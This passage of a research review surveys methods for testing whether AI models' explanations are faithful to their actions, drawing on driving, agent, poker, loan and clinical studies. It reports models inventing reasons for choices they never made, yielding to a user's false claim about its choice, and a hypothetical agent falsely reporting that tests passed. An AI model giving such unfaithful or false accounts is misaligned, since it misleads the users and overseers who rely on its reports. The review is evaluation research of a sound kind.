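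Some of the evidence in these reports comes from the agent itself. If only the agent's own notes support a requirement, it counts as "self grounded", which the system accepts. A reader who wants an external reference needs support from tool output. The explanations also describe only what the log contains, and Vineis and colleagues don't assess whether the agent's final answer was right.

### Matching driving plans to the road

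Comparing a sentence with a physical action can also require an external reference. A driving model outputs its trajectory as a list of positions and headings, which doesn't show where the lanes are. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied 150 reasoning-trajectory pairs from Alpamayo 1.5, a later model in the same family as *Alpamayo-R1*.

The first check compared the reasoning with the scene, without looking at the trajectory. The reasoning was unreliable in 50 of the 150 cases, usually because it described something that wasn't there. For example, the model planned to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead in its lane, but that vehicle was in the next lane. If the car carried out this plan, the reasoning could pass a check against the trajectory despite the false premise. Among the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the trajectory.

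Yu and colleagues then tested whether language models could find those 26 mismatches. In one version, the judge received the reasoning and the raw positions. In another, it also received the car's distance from the centre of its lane, calculated from a detailed map. One explanation was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane." The car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But the road curved right, so the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, which on its own appears to contradict the explanation.

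With the lane data, Claude Opus 5.5 found 21 of the 26 mismatches instead of 18, and its false alarms fell from 15 to 4. All four judges' F1 scores, which combine the share of mismatches found with the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. Lane data didn't help with claims about other vehicles, such as whether a car is keeping its distance, because it doesn't show where those vehicles are.

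Trajectories that didn't match the reasoning were also unsafe more often (7 of 26) than those that did (2 of 74). These numbers are small, and one person labelled most of the cases, but the 2 exceptions show that a car can follow its stated reasoning and still do something dangerous.

### Cost and multiple correct actions

Some references take much more work to obtain than others. A log takes little once a system records its tool calls, and Smyth and colleagues could measure which files an agent had read without any human labels. Annotators, however, have to supply the correct action for every screen of a phone task. GroundEval needs software that connects it to the agent's framework, and although the program drafts the contract from an observed run, a person has to review it and add any checks that the run didn't involve. The record of tool calls also omits evidence placed in the prompt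 beforehand.

Much of this work only has to be done once, since developers can reuse a contract or a set of correct actions for later models. A more serious limit is that nobody has the correct action in advance when an agent does a new task. Ground-Truth Alignment is therefore a method for benchmarks and training, while logs and maps are also available during use. Checking against them can still be too slow. Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds, but one of the better judges, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, typically took 3.75 seconds to check a plan with the lane data. A faster judge, Jev 1.14, took about 0.1 seconds but raised false alarms on 22 of the 74 matching plans.

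Scoring against a single correct action can also penalise good alternatives. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, an agent in a news app wrote that it would tap the back button in the top left corner, but then pressed the phone's own back key. The reference was the back key, so the step counted as a reasoning gap, although either action would presumably have left the page. Cai and colleagues describe an agent that made a valid tap on a product image, but away from its centre and outside the permitted distance from the reference point.

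Such cases inflate the measured gaps, but they don't count against references in general. AndroidWorld and the desktop benchmark score whether the agent completed the task, so it can take any route that works. GroundEval's contracts specify what the agent has to check but leave the order of its actions open. But a successful outcome is weak evidence that the reasoning behind any single step was right.

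### Correct explanations that are still unfaithful

If the car went around the fallen tree only because the vehicle ahead did, it would still pass a comparison with a log, the scene and an expert's manoeuvre. Ground-Truth Alignment has the same flaw and would give a perfect score to a phone agent that tapped "Confirm" because the button was green but wrote that the user had asked to complete the order.

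A measured causal effect is the only reference in the table that directly addresses this problem. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives an example from a simple grid world, where editing the agents' written reasoning strongly redirected their preferences between actions. Editing an internal representation that predicted how decisive they would be had much less effect. Researchers could also recover information about the state of the world from agents that acted badly, so an agent can represent a fact without acting on it.

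The result may not carry over to other models. Yu and colleagues cite a driving benchmark on which Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning influenced its actions, while ORION's did not. A developer who wants to know whether a model's reasoning affects what it does has to test that model, and the test covers only the influences that someone thought to vary.

However, people don't always need to know what caused an agent to make a claim. If an agent reports that all tests pass but the log contains no test run, the user should not release the software, whatever the cause of the false report. Users can catch such claims by checking logs and records of the environment, which a more persuasive explanation from the agent would not change.

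## Why a score can stay constant when the action changes

If a score carries information about why a model acted, replacing the action should usually change the score. Researchers can test this with an action swap, in which they hold the input x fixed, replace the action a with another action a′, and score the explanation again. JUPE, the benchmark of multimodal judges, held the answer fixed and varied the explanation, so it can't show whether a judge's score would change if the answer changed.

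### Three routes to the same score

After the swap, the model may also write a new explanation, e′. The change in the score then has two parts:

S(x, e′, a′) − S(x, e, a) = [S(x, e, a′) − S(x, e, a)] + [S(x, e′, a′) − S(x, e, a′)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing only the action, and the second is the effect of then rewriting the explanation. The total can be zero, or close to it, for three reasons:

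- The action is not an input. A judge that computes S(x, e) gives the same score with a and a′, so the first bracket is zero. Rewriting the explanation can still move the score, but only by making the text more or less convincing.
- The rewritten explanation fits the new action. A consistency check falls from R(e, a) = 1 to R(e, a′) = 0 when only the action changes, then returns to R(e′, a′) = 1. The brackets are −1 and +1, and they cancel.
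- The scorer loses the difference between the actions. It receives a but works with a cruder version g(a), such as the direction of a trade without its size. If g(a) = g(a′), the first bracket is zero. A scorer that ignores the action is an extreme case, because its g(a) is the same for every action.

### A loan decision with the outcome swapped

In this constructed example, an applicant earns $5,000 a month and would pay $1,900 a month on her debts, including the new loan. That is 38% of her income. The bank's policy is to approve applications below 40% and refer the rest to a loan officer. She has been in her job for eight months, which is irrelevant under the policy. The model approves the loan and writes explanation e:

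*Her debt payments would be 38% of her income, below the 40% limit, so the application qualifies.*

A researcher then replaces the approval with a referral. If the model has to explain the referral, it might write e′:

*Her debt payments would be 38% of her income, close to the 40% limit, and she has been in her job for only eight months, so a loan officer should look at the application.*

The table compares four ways of scoring these explanations. The judges' ratings are invented, and the other two rows follow from the definitions. The correct action is approval. The reference-based score gives half a point if the explanation implies approval, which is what Ground-Truth Alignment measures, and half a point if the model approves.

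| Score | Approval with e | Referral with e | Referral with e′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads only the application and the explanation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Judge that also reads the decision | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Consistency check, R | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reference-based score | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the explanation is held fixed, the swap changes the scores from both the consistency check and the judge that reads the decision. Once the model rewrites the explanation, those scores return to, or very near, their original values, and only the reference-based score still differs. That difference depends on the policy having one right answer. If lenders had discretion between 35% and 40%, both decisions would be correct and the reference-based score would also stay at 1.

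The bank also can't tell from the lower score why the model referred her. If the model referred her only because she applied at a particular branch, e′ is false even though it fits the referral perfectly.

A high score after the rewrite can be correct. A model that samples its answers might weigh her short time in the job more heavily in one run than in another, and then both explanations could be faithful. The swap is most informative when something other than the model's reasons selected a′, so the researcher knows that the reasons in e′ did not produce it.

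### Explanations for choices the model did not make

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, created a similar situation with a guessing game. A program showed a model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly, and entered the reply "DONE" on its behalf, so every run had the same transcript. Because the model computes its next output from the transcript, no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. When the program later asked the model which option it had chosen, its answers across runs included all ten.

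Random sampling in effect swapped the action. Shkolnikov put the sampled answer into the transcript and asked the model to explain that choice in a sentence beginning "I chose index N because". The explanations followed whichever option was sampled. In a control, the prompt gave a choice and a reason in advance (option 8, because it is an even-numbered option), and the models reported that reason. The two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, can repeat a reason already in the transcript, but they also produce one when the transcript contains none.

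An explanation of this kind might still be partly true. A model that tends to favour even numbers could correctly cite that tendency, but the tendency wouldn't explain why this run produced 8 and another produced 4. The required opening also made it easy to name the right option. The result shows which choice the explanations supported, but gives little evidence of how convincing they were.

In Shkolnikov's game, the models had no earlier choice to remember. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested models that had one, using a method from psychology called choice blindness. In the original experiments, researchers secretly swapped a person's choice and then asked the person to explain it. Wu had 15 models pick the better chatbot response in each of 200 pairs and justify the choice. Wu then calmly told each model that it had picked the other response and asked what made that one stronger.

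In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 picked response B and called response A "unhelpful and repetitive". After the false statement, it preferred A and said it "stays focused, clear, and relevant". Each explanation fits its choice, so each would pass a check that looked only at that choice and explanation. A check that also compared the two explanations would catch the contradiction.

Most models rarely accepted the false choice. Nine of the 15 did so in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. Models accepted it more often when their original preference was weak. These results limit the second route, because most models usually object instead of writing a new explanation when their earlier answer is still in the conversation.

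Wu then repeated the test with a first turn that gave only the letter of the chosen response, without a justification. Acceptance rose significantly in four models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that models detect the swap by shallow text matching rather than self-monitoring. That may be right for these four models, but six others still caught nearly every false attribution, and one accepted fewer than before.

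Some of the models that accepted a false choice may have noticed that it was false but deferred to the user. In another condition, Wu attributed the choice correctly but told the model that the other response was much better and that it should reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the 13 models with valid data for this condition.

People missed far more swaps in a similar experiment. Fifty participants compared pairs of responses on a website, which swapped 200 of their choices before asking for a justification. They failed to report 91% of the swaps. Their task was harder than the one given to models because the justification page displayed only the swapped response. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people associate Venus with Lucifer. The website then showed the other response, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific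 and accurate information". Justifications for undetected swaps were indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and writing time, so a judge could not use either to tell them apart.

### Scorers that misread the action

A scorer that extracts the wrong decision from a text can miss a real mismatch or report a false one. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and compared the decision stated in their reasoning with the move they made. A simple program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise". Among the decisions it could extract, it reported mismatches in 26.4% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the models had to state their decision on a separate line, the rates were 0.7% and 1.8%. The models often mentioned several possible moves before settling on one, and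 the program frequently picked the wrong one.

This is strong evidence against treating every measured gap between text and action as unfaithfulness. The low rates are weaker evidence for faithfulness, because the prompt asks for the decision line shortly before the move, so the model mostly has to repeat a word. Wang also compared decisions as they occurred, without swapping any.

Wang finds the remaining gap one step earlier, between the reasoning and the conclusion. In a separate run, Haiku wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, a decision rule and its decision. The pot odds are the amount needed to call divided by the pot after the call. The prompt's rule was to fold if the chance of winning is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 0.42 chance of winning against pot odds of 0.167 and restated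 the rule correctly, but decided to call because of the hand's "marginal strength". The rule required a raise. A check that the move matches the stated decision would not detect this error.

As an external reference, Wang used a similar rule and estimated the chance of winning from 500 simulations per decision. Haiku's decisions matched this reference 62.1% of the time. Among the errors that Wang could interpret, 37.8% involved a bad estimate of the chance of winning, 33.4% involved misapplying the rule, and 28.8% were close calls. When Haiku misapplied the rule, it chose a more cautious move in 99.5% of cases. Instructing it to apply the rule mechanically reduced misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Misapplications made up only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's interpretable errors.

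Wang argues that the misapplications don't depend on the reference, because the decision contradicts the agent's own numbers and rule. This is true of each case, but the percentages cover only decisions that were wrong according to the reference. The reference is also a simple rule, not ideal play, so some of Haiku's cautious decisions may have been good poker. Its remark about marginal strength could be the real reason for the call, in which case the unfaithful part of the explanation would be the rule it restated but didn't use.

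*CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) used two measures of whether AI agents' investment decisions followed from their analysis. The first, signal-action agreement, is the share of proposed trades that go in the direction suggested by a combination of price momentum, earnings surprises and news sentiment. For the second, a language model from outside the tested group read the agent's analysis and portfolio, then rated from 1 to 5 how coherently the portfolio followed from the analysis.

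In a simulation covering a year of market data, average agreement was 0.58, while the judge's average rating was 0.28 when rescaled from 0 to 1. In a four-week trial with live prices, simulated money and newer models, the figures were 0.63 and 0.40. Qu and Chen warn that the difference is not a calibrated effect size. Trades in random directions would score about 0.5 for agreement, so 0.58 is also low.

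The two measures diverge partly because they score different actions. Agreement is calculated from the trades the agent proposes, whereas the judge is given the portfolio after an optimiser and the risk limits have altered it. If the optimiser replaces the agent's unequal weights with equal ones, agreement stays the same, but the judge's rating may fall. Agreement also doesn't depend on the size of a trade, so buying a little of a stock scores the same as buying a lot. And because agreement compares trades with market signals rather than with the agent's explanation, the agent could give a different explanation without changing the score.

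The judge's low ratings don't seem to be specific to one model. A second judge gave almost the same gap for the simulated year, 0.27 compared with 0.30. A person's blind ratings of 50 rounds also correlated with the judge's at 0.60, though this person was one of the two authors.

### Changing the reasoning to see whether the action follows

When a model writes its reasoning before it acts, researchers can reverse the test by changing the explanation and observing the action. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the scene fixed, edited the model's reasoning, and had the model compute a new trajectory. In one edit, they swapped "left" and "right" in the sentence "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side."

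Any change of wording can disturb a trajectory a little. To control for this, Manalu and colleagues also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = D(a_edit, a_original) − D(a_paraphrase, a_original)

D is the average distance between corresponding points on two trajectories. Because some models' trajectories move more easily than others', the researchers expressed each effect as a percentage of the change from blanking the camera images. The table gives these percentages, calculated from the published distances. AutoVLA appears twice because they tested it on two datasets.

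| Model and dataset | Reasoning deleted | Replaced with filler | Decision taken from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

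All three changes of meaning affected Alpamayo 1.5, but the largest effect was about 0.64 metres, or 19.46% of the 3.28-metre effect of blanking the reasoning. Removing the reasoning also affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

The differences between the columns are more informative than the size of any one percentage, because the percentages don't measure how much of a driving decision comes from the reasoning. A model without camera images can plan a path almost anywhere, while a nudge to the right instead of the left may shift the car by only a metre or so. Some edits also contradict the images. One replaces a plan to stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk with the statement that the path is clear, and a good driving model shouldn't act on that statement.

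Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's original trajectory went to the side named in its original reasoning. On DriveLM, the two matched in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, and 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5, the last being slightly fewer than guessing would give. The median endpoints of AutoVLA's "left" and "right" trajectories were 7.06 metres apart, compared with 0.01 metres for Alpamayo 1.5.

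AutoVLA would usually pass a consistency check on direction, yet inserting a decision from another scene barely changes its path. In this respect it resembles a car that computes its trajectory directly from the camera image and generates a matching explanation separately. The driving instructions in AutoVLA's prompt might determine both the text and the turn, so the two would agree without either causing the other.

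The result for Alpamayo 1.5 probably overstates the mismatch. The test checks only which side the trajectory ends on, which can mislead when the road curves, as in Yu and colleagues' trash-bin example. They found a mismatch rate of only 26% for the same model, although they used different scenes and also counted other kinds of claims.

In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues edited the images to remove the object that a model's reasoning had cited, then had the model write new reasoning and plan a new trajectory. The models never reasoned as if the object were still there, which suggests that the explanations do depend on the images. But the trajectory didn't always match the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first gave its plan as nudging right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it gave its plan as nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its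 trajectory stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often such mismatches occurred.

Written reasoning had much more influence in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, where the model gpt-oss-20b moves through a small grid to find a key, a door and a goal. In 396 cases, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move, then made the model choose immediately. On average, it gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the inserted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made for that prompt.

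The researchers added one sentence stating that the model should double-check and that its second-favourite move was correct. The model switched to that move in every case where it had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. The model's preference typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, so much of the later text didn't change the choice, though a contrary sentence still could.

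Because the added sentence names a move, the model may have copied that move without weighing any reasons. Accurate statements about the grid didn't always influence its choice as strongly. In three cases, the model chose to walk into a wall even though it correctly reported in a separate query that this direction was blocked.

The driving and grid-world results may be compatible. A model that picks one of four words can easily copy the word from its reasoning, whereas a driving model has to turn a sentence into a path and may have learned to compute most of that path from the images.

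### An action swap that would settle the dispute

Wu counted how often models accepted a false choice, and Shkolnikov examined which choice the explanations defended. To learn whether scores carry information about why a model acted, researchers would also need to score such explanations and compare them with explanations they know to be true.

Researchers could use loan applications for which the bank's policy allows either decision. For half of them, the researchers would flip a coin to choose the decision and record it in the transcript as the model's own. Shkolnikov has already used a random selector in place of a model to return yes-or-no answers, but without asking for explanations. For the other half, the model would follow a hidden rule to refer anyone with less than a year in their job, and the researchers would use repeated runs to confirm that changing this fact changes the decision.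 The model would then explain every decision. If it attributed a referral to the applicant's short time in her job, that explanation would be true if the model had followed the rule but false if the coin had chosen the decision, even if the wording were identical.

The scorers would see the application and the explanation, as well as the decision if their method uses it. They would not see the rule or the coin. The researchers would also pair each explanation with the opposite decision to test whether the scorer uses the decision. As a control, they would reword the decision without changing it, for example from "refer" to "send to a loan officer".

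If a judge rates both groups equally highly, its d′ for telling true explanations from false ones is near zero, and its scores carry no information about why the decision occurred. Both groups would probably also pass a check of R(e, a) on a single application, since a referral fits the explanation in either case.

Supporters of consistency checks should expect better results from checks that alter the input. The researchers could change the applicant's time in her job to eight years and repeat the whole procedure many times. Each repetition must include the coin toss, because rerunning the model alone would show how it tends to decide, which had no influence on the original decision. Referrals should disappear or become much rarer under the rule, but stay at about half under the coin. If the checks separate the two groups, comparing outputs can reveal a false reason without anyone looking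 inside the model. If they don't, perhaps because the explanations are too vague to imply a particular change, the objection to consistency checks holds in practice.

Reasoning written before the action needs a different version of the test, because a coin toss after the reasoning would remove any link between the two. The researchers would change the stated reasons and the stated decision separately, with a paraphrase as a control for each. They would count how often the action changes to the one the edited text implies, instead of measuring only how much it changes. If changing the decision reverses the action but changing the reasons has no effect, the model carries out its stated conclusion without relying on the reasons it gives. Wang's poker results suggest that some models would do this, since Haiku almost always made the move it had announced, even when its own numbers and rule implied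 a different one.

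## Whether high scores go with faithful explanations

To find out whether a score tracks faithfulness, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. The coin toss in the loan test would supply unfaithful ones, because no stated reason could have produced the decision. Because a model's true reasons are otherwise unknown, researchers have either altered models so that they know which facts the answers should rest on, or picked a measurable effect that faithful explanations should have and compared other scores with it.

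### Pairs of explanations from edited models

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make two edited versions of a language model for each question. For "Is Rihanna a singer?", for example, they change her occupation to researcher in one version and lawyer in the other. Both versions should answer no, but the explanation that she is a researcher is faithful only for the first.

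They call this method Causal Diagnosticity. A metric scores both explanations for the same version of the model, and its diagnosticity, D, measures how often it prefers the faithful one:

D = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ · ties) / all pairs

A metric that assigns random scores has an expected D of 0.5. Both explanations support the same answer, so a metric can't do well just by giving correct answers higher scores.

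The method covers four tasks:

- Fact-checking: yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- Analogies: the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with a country. In one version both cities are capitals. In the other, an edit removes a capital, so the answer has to rest on each city merely being in its country.
- Object counting: two of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. After an edit that makes the countertop a fruit and the grape furniture, the answer is still two.
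- Multi-step reasoning: 200 questions in which the researchers changed one fact in the chain without changing the answer.

The table lists D for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order. Simulatability here means whether a smaller model predicts the answer better with the explanation than without it. The four tests that alter the reasoning come from Lanham and colleagues. CC-SHAP, which compares input contributions, comes from Parcalabescu and Frank.

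| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.66 |
| Simulatability, post-hoc | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |
| Cut the reasoning off early | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
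| Insert a mistake | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |

The metric that replaces the reasoning with dots performed best overall and was the only one significantly better than chance in every column for both models. Most other metrics were close to chance on at least two tasks.

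The good results depend on a change that Zaman and Srivastava made to the tests. Lanham and colleagues had recorded only whether the answer changed, whereas the scores in the table are based on how far its probability fell. With the original pass-or-fail rule, the four tests scored between 0.44 and 0.57 on Qwen, and the test with dots fell from 0.83 to 0.50 on fact-checking. This is probably because, in most pairs, removing either explanation leaves the answer unchanged, which produces a tie. The pass-or-fail versions may still reveal differences between whole tasks, but they were almost useless for identifying which of two explanations was faithful.

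### Whether edited models are a fair test

In the main experiments, an edit is a new fact added to the prompt, and the model may ignore it. Zaman and Srivastava checked for this by measuring how surprising each explanation was to the edited model, since the faithful one should be less surprising. It was less surprising in nearly all the fact-checking pairs but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the analogy edits contradict well-known facts about capitals. Many "faithful" explanations in the analogy task may therefore be mislabelled, so CC-SHAP's scores of 0.32 and 0.94 on that task are weak evidence about how good CC-SHAP is. Changing the model's weights instead of its prompt worked better for analogies and counting but much worse for fact-checking.

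The fact-checking task has the opposite problem, because it may be too easy. Choosing the less surprising explanation picks the faithful one almost every time, which beats every metric in the table, yet surprise measures only how expected a text is. The test with dots may succeed for a similar reason. Its score for an explanation is

p(answer | explanation) − p(answer | dots)

If the same number of dots replaces each explanation, the second term cancels when the two scores are compared, and the explanation that makes the answer more probable scores higher. In the main experiments, the number of dots varied with the length of the explanation, but using the same number for both improved D on three tasks and left it stable on the fourth.

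These results show that the metric can often detect an explanation that contradicts a fact in the model's prompt, but not that it can identify which of two true statements produced the answer. The rejected job candidate did have a biology degree, so an explanation that cited it would contradict nothing, even if the model had rejected her for belonging to the chess club.

The researchers also wrote most of the explanations themselves, to fit the edits. The metrics generally did worse on explanations that Qwen wrote, but the difference wasn't significant. The method also can't evaluate tests that need a new explanation after the input changes, such as Atanasova and colleagues' word-insertion test.

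Two other tests of evaluators also found faults. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared its own metrics on models that should differ in faithfulness, and one metric ranked them in the reverse of the expected order. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) labels individual chains of thought as faithful or not and finds that existing detection methods are unreliable. However, its labels are based on observable signals, and the paper leaves open whether these match how the model decided.

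### Accuracy, consistency and agreement on clinical questions

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether three common signs of reliability go with faithful explanations. They gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered and cited up to five clinical concepts as its key factors. The researchers then removed the concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. Their Causal Faithfulness Score is

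CFS = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (all cited concepts)

One question describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and asks what further tests would probably show. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone. The answer changed when the researchers removed the heart defect from the question, but not when they removed the small jaw and cleft palate. Three of the five cited concepts changed the answer when removed, so the CFS was 0.60.

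The average CFS was only 0.233, and it was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). It also tended to be lower when a model gave the same answer more consistently over ten runs (a rank correlation of −0.47). Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Bolla and colleagues infer that correct and consistent answers often come from shortcuts, which the models then justify with plausible medical language.

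However, the study describes no control for answers that change between runs even when the question isn't edited. Its other measurements indicate how large this problem could be. If a model's most common answer accounts for 73% of its runs, two runs on the same unedited question will disagree at least 27% of the time. The last column below applies this calculation to the published consistency figures.

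| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after a paraphrase | Two runs disagree without any edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% | at least 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% | at least 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% | at least 8% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% | at least 9% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% | at least 4% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% | at least 27% |

For three of the six models, a paraphrase meant to keep every clinical detail changed the answer at least as often as removing a supposedly decisive concept. One of the three paraphrases changed the answer to the question about the newborn. The repeated runs used a fairly random sampling setting, and the paper doesn't give the setting for the removals, so the last column may overstate the noise. Herrewijnen and colleagues criticise faithfulness tests in general for rarely measuring this sensitivity separately.

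Random changes alone would produce a negative correlation between consistency and CFS, because a model that keeps changing its answer will also change it after a removal. On the questions where MedGemma was least consistent, its CFS was 0.90. Incorrect answers are probably less stable too, which could explain at least some of their higher scores. Redundancy could explain more of the difference, since removing one of five signs of the same disease may leave the diagnosis unchanged even when the model used all five.

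The low overlap between models is also hard to interpret, because even repeated runs of the same model shared only 3–13% of their cited concepts. DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning text varied most between runs, had the highest CFS, and MiniMax, whose text was among the most stable, had the lowest. Six models are too few to establish a relationship, and Bolla and colleagues report no direct correlation.

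The study still gives some reason not to treat a correct or consistent answer as evidence that the model relied on the reasons it cited. MiniMax gave the same answer in 91% of runs, but removing a concept it had cited usually didn't change its answer. However, the results don't establish that correct or consistent answers come with less faithful explanations.

### Comparing explanations with random words

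A random baseline addresses part of this problem. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, apply one to lists of important words, which they extract from a model's attention weights or gradients instead of asking the model. They keep the listed words, delete or replace the rest, and measure how much of the prediction survives. If s is the model's score for its original prediction, the retained share is

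[s(kept words) − s(empty text)] / [s(full text) − s(empty text)]

In their illustration, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and the listed words are "gorgeous" and "seductive". The score is 0.72 with only these two words and 0.50 with no text, so the retained share is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. The researchers repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of two words. If the listed words beat 46 of them, the win rate is 92%. When the researchers fill the gaps with words from other reviews instead of leaving them empty, the retained share falls to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

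The same thing happened with real data. For Llama 3.2 on a task with pairs of sentences, lists based on attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the two rates were almost equal (77.3% and 77.5%). Neither method is always stricter, since replacement gave higher win rates than deletion for most models on long film reviews. Switching methods moved five of the 28 combinations of model and task across the threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

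With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations had win rates below 50%, which the paper calls worse than random. Half of those were between 45% and 50%, so "no better than random" is more accurate for them. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which often picked words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

The baseline also matters for written reasoning. In one test, removing the steps marked as important from Llama-70B's chains of thought on common-sense questions badly damaged the result, scoring 0.95 out of 1 on a standard metric. But this did more damage than removing random steps only 19% of the time, so removing almost any steps would have had a similar effect.

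Basu and Chakraborty then compared win rates with plausibility, measured as the overlap between the listed words and those people had marked as important. For three models on the sentence-pair task, the correlations were all below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, the study would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more, so any relationship on this task is weak. But word overlap is a narrow measure of plausibility, and the study didn't have a judge rate written explanations. The result is consistent with the view that persuasive prose is little evidence of faithfulness, but doesn't test it directly.

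Other evidence suggests that the relationship between plausibility and faithfulness depends on whether model size or the prompt varies. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, much as Madsen and colleagues did. Larger models produced edits that were both more faithful and closer to the evidence people considered important. But prompting a model to base its edits on a rationale made the edits closer to human judgment and less faithful. A developer who compares models of different sizes might therefore find that plausibility and faithfulness rise together, and then lose faithfulness by tuning the prompt for plausibility.

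### Whether the stated reasons are necessary or sufficient

The clinical study removes one cited concept at a time and leaves the rest, which tests whether each concept is necessary. A sufficiency test keeps the cited factor and removes the others. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, ran both tests on eight recent versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. In one task, a model matched a client to one of 13 financial advisors and named the three most influential of the client's 18 features. In the other, it rated how risky a prompt was and named the three most important risks.

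The features that the models listed first tended to have more influence, but the relationship was only moderate. The average rank correlations were 0.35 for both necessity and sufficiency in the advisor task, and 0.43 and 0.58 in the risk task. In about 58% of advisor recommendations, some uncited feature scored higher than the weakest cited one. This happened in only 26% (necessity) and 9% (sufficiency) of risk ratings. Part of the difference comes from the number of uncited features. The advisor task left 15 uncited, so at least one of them could easily score higher than the weakest of the three cited. Each risky prompt contained only three or four risks, so usually at most one was left uncited.

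More reasoning improved GPT-5.4's choice of features. The share of advisor recommendations that omitted a more sufficient feature fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. Its ranking of the cited features did not improve as steadily.

These tests need a fixed list of features. To measure sufficiency for free text, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, introduce SCSuff, short for self-consistent sufficiency. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the procedure has four steps:

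1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Given the explanation, the same model writes other inputs that could have the same explanation.
3. The model answers these new inputs.
4. The researchers compare its outputs on the new inputs with its output on the original.

Suppose a model's explanation for approving a loan is that the applicant's debt payments were below 40% of her income. The new inputs would describe other applicants below 40%, with different jobs, savings and branches. The explanation is sufficient if the model approves them all, but incomplete if it approves only those at one branch. This test can reveal the branch's influence even if the researchers didn't suspect it beforehand, whereas the test by Turpin and colleagues can find only an influence that someone has planted.

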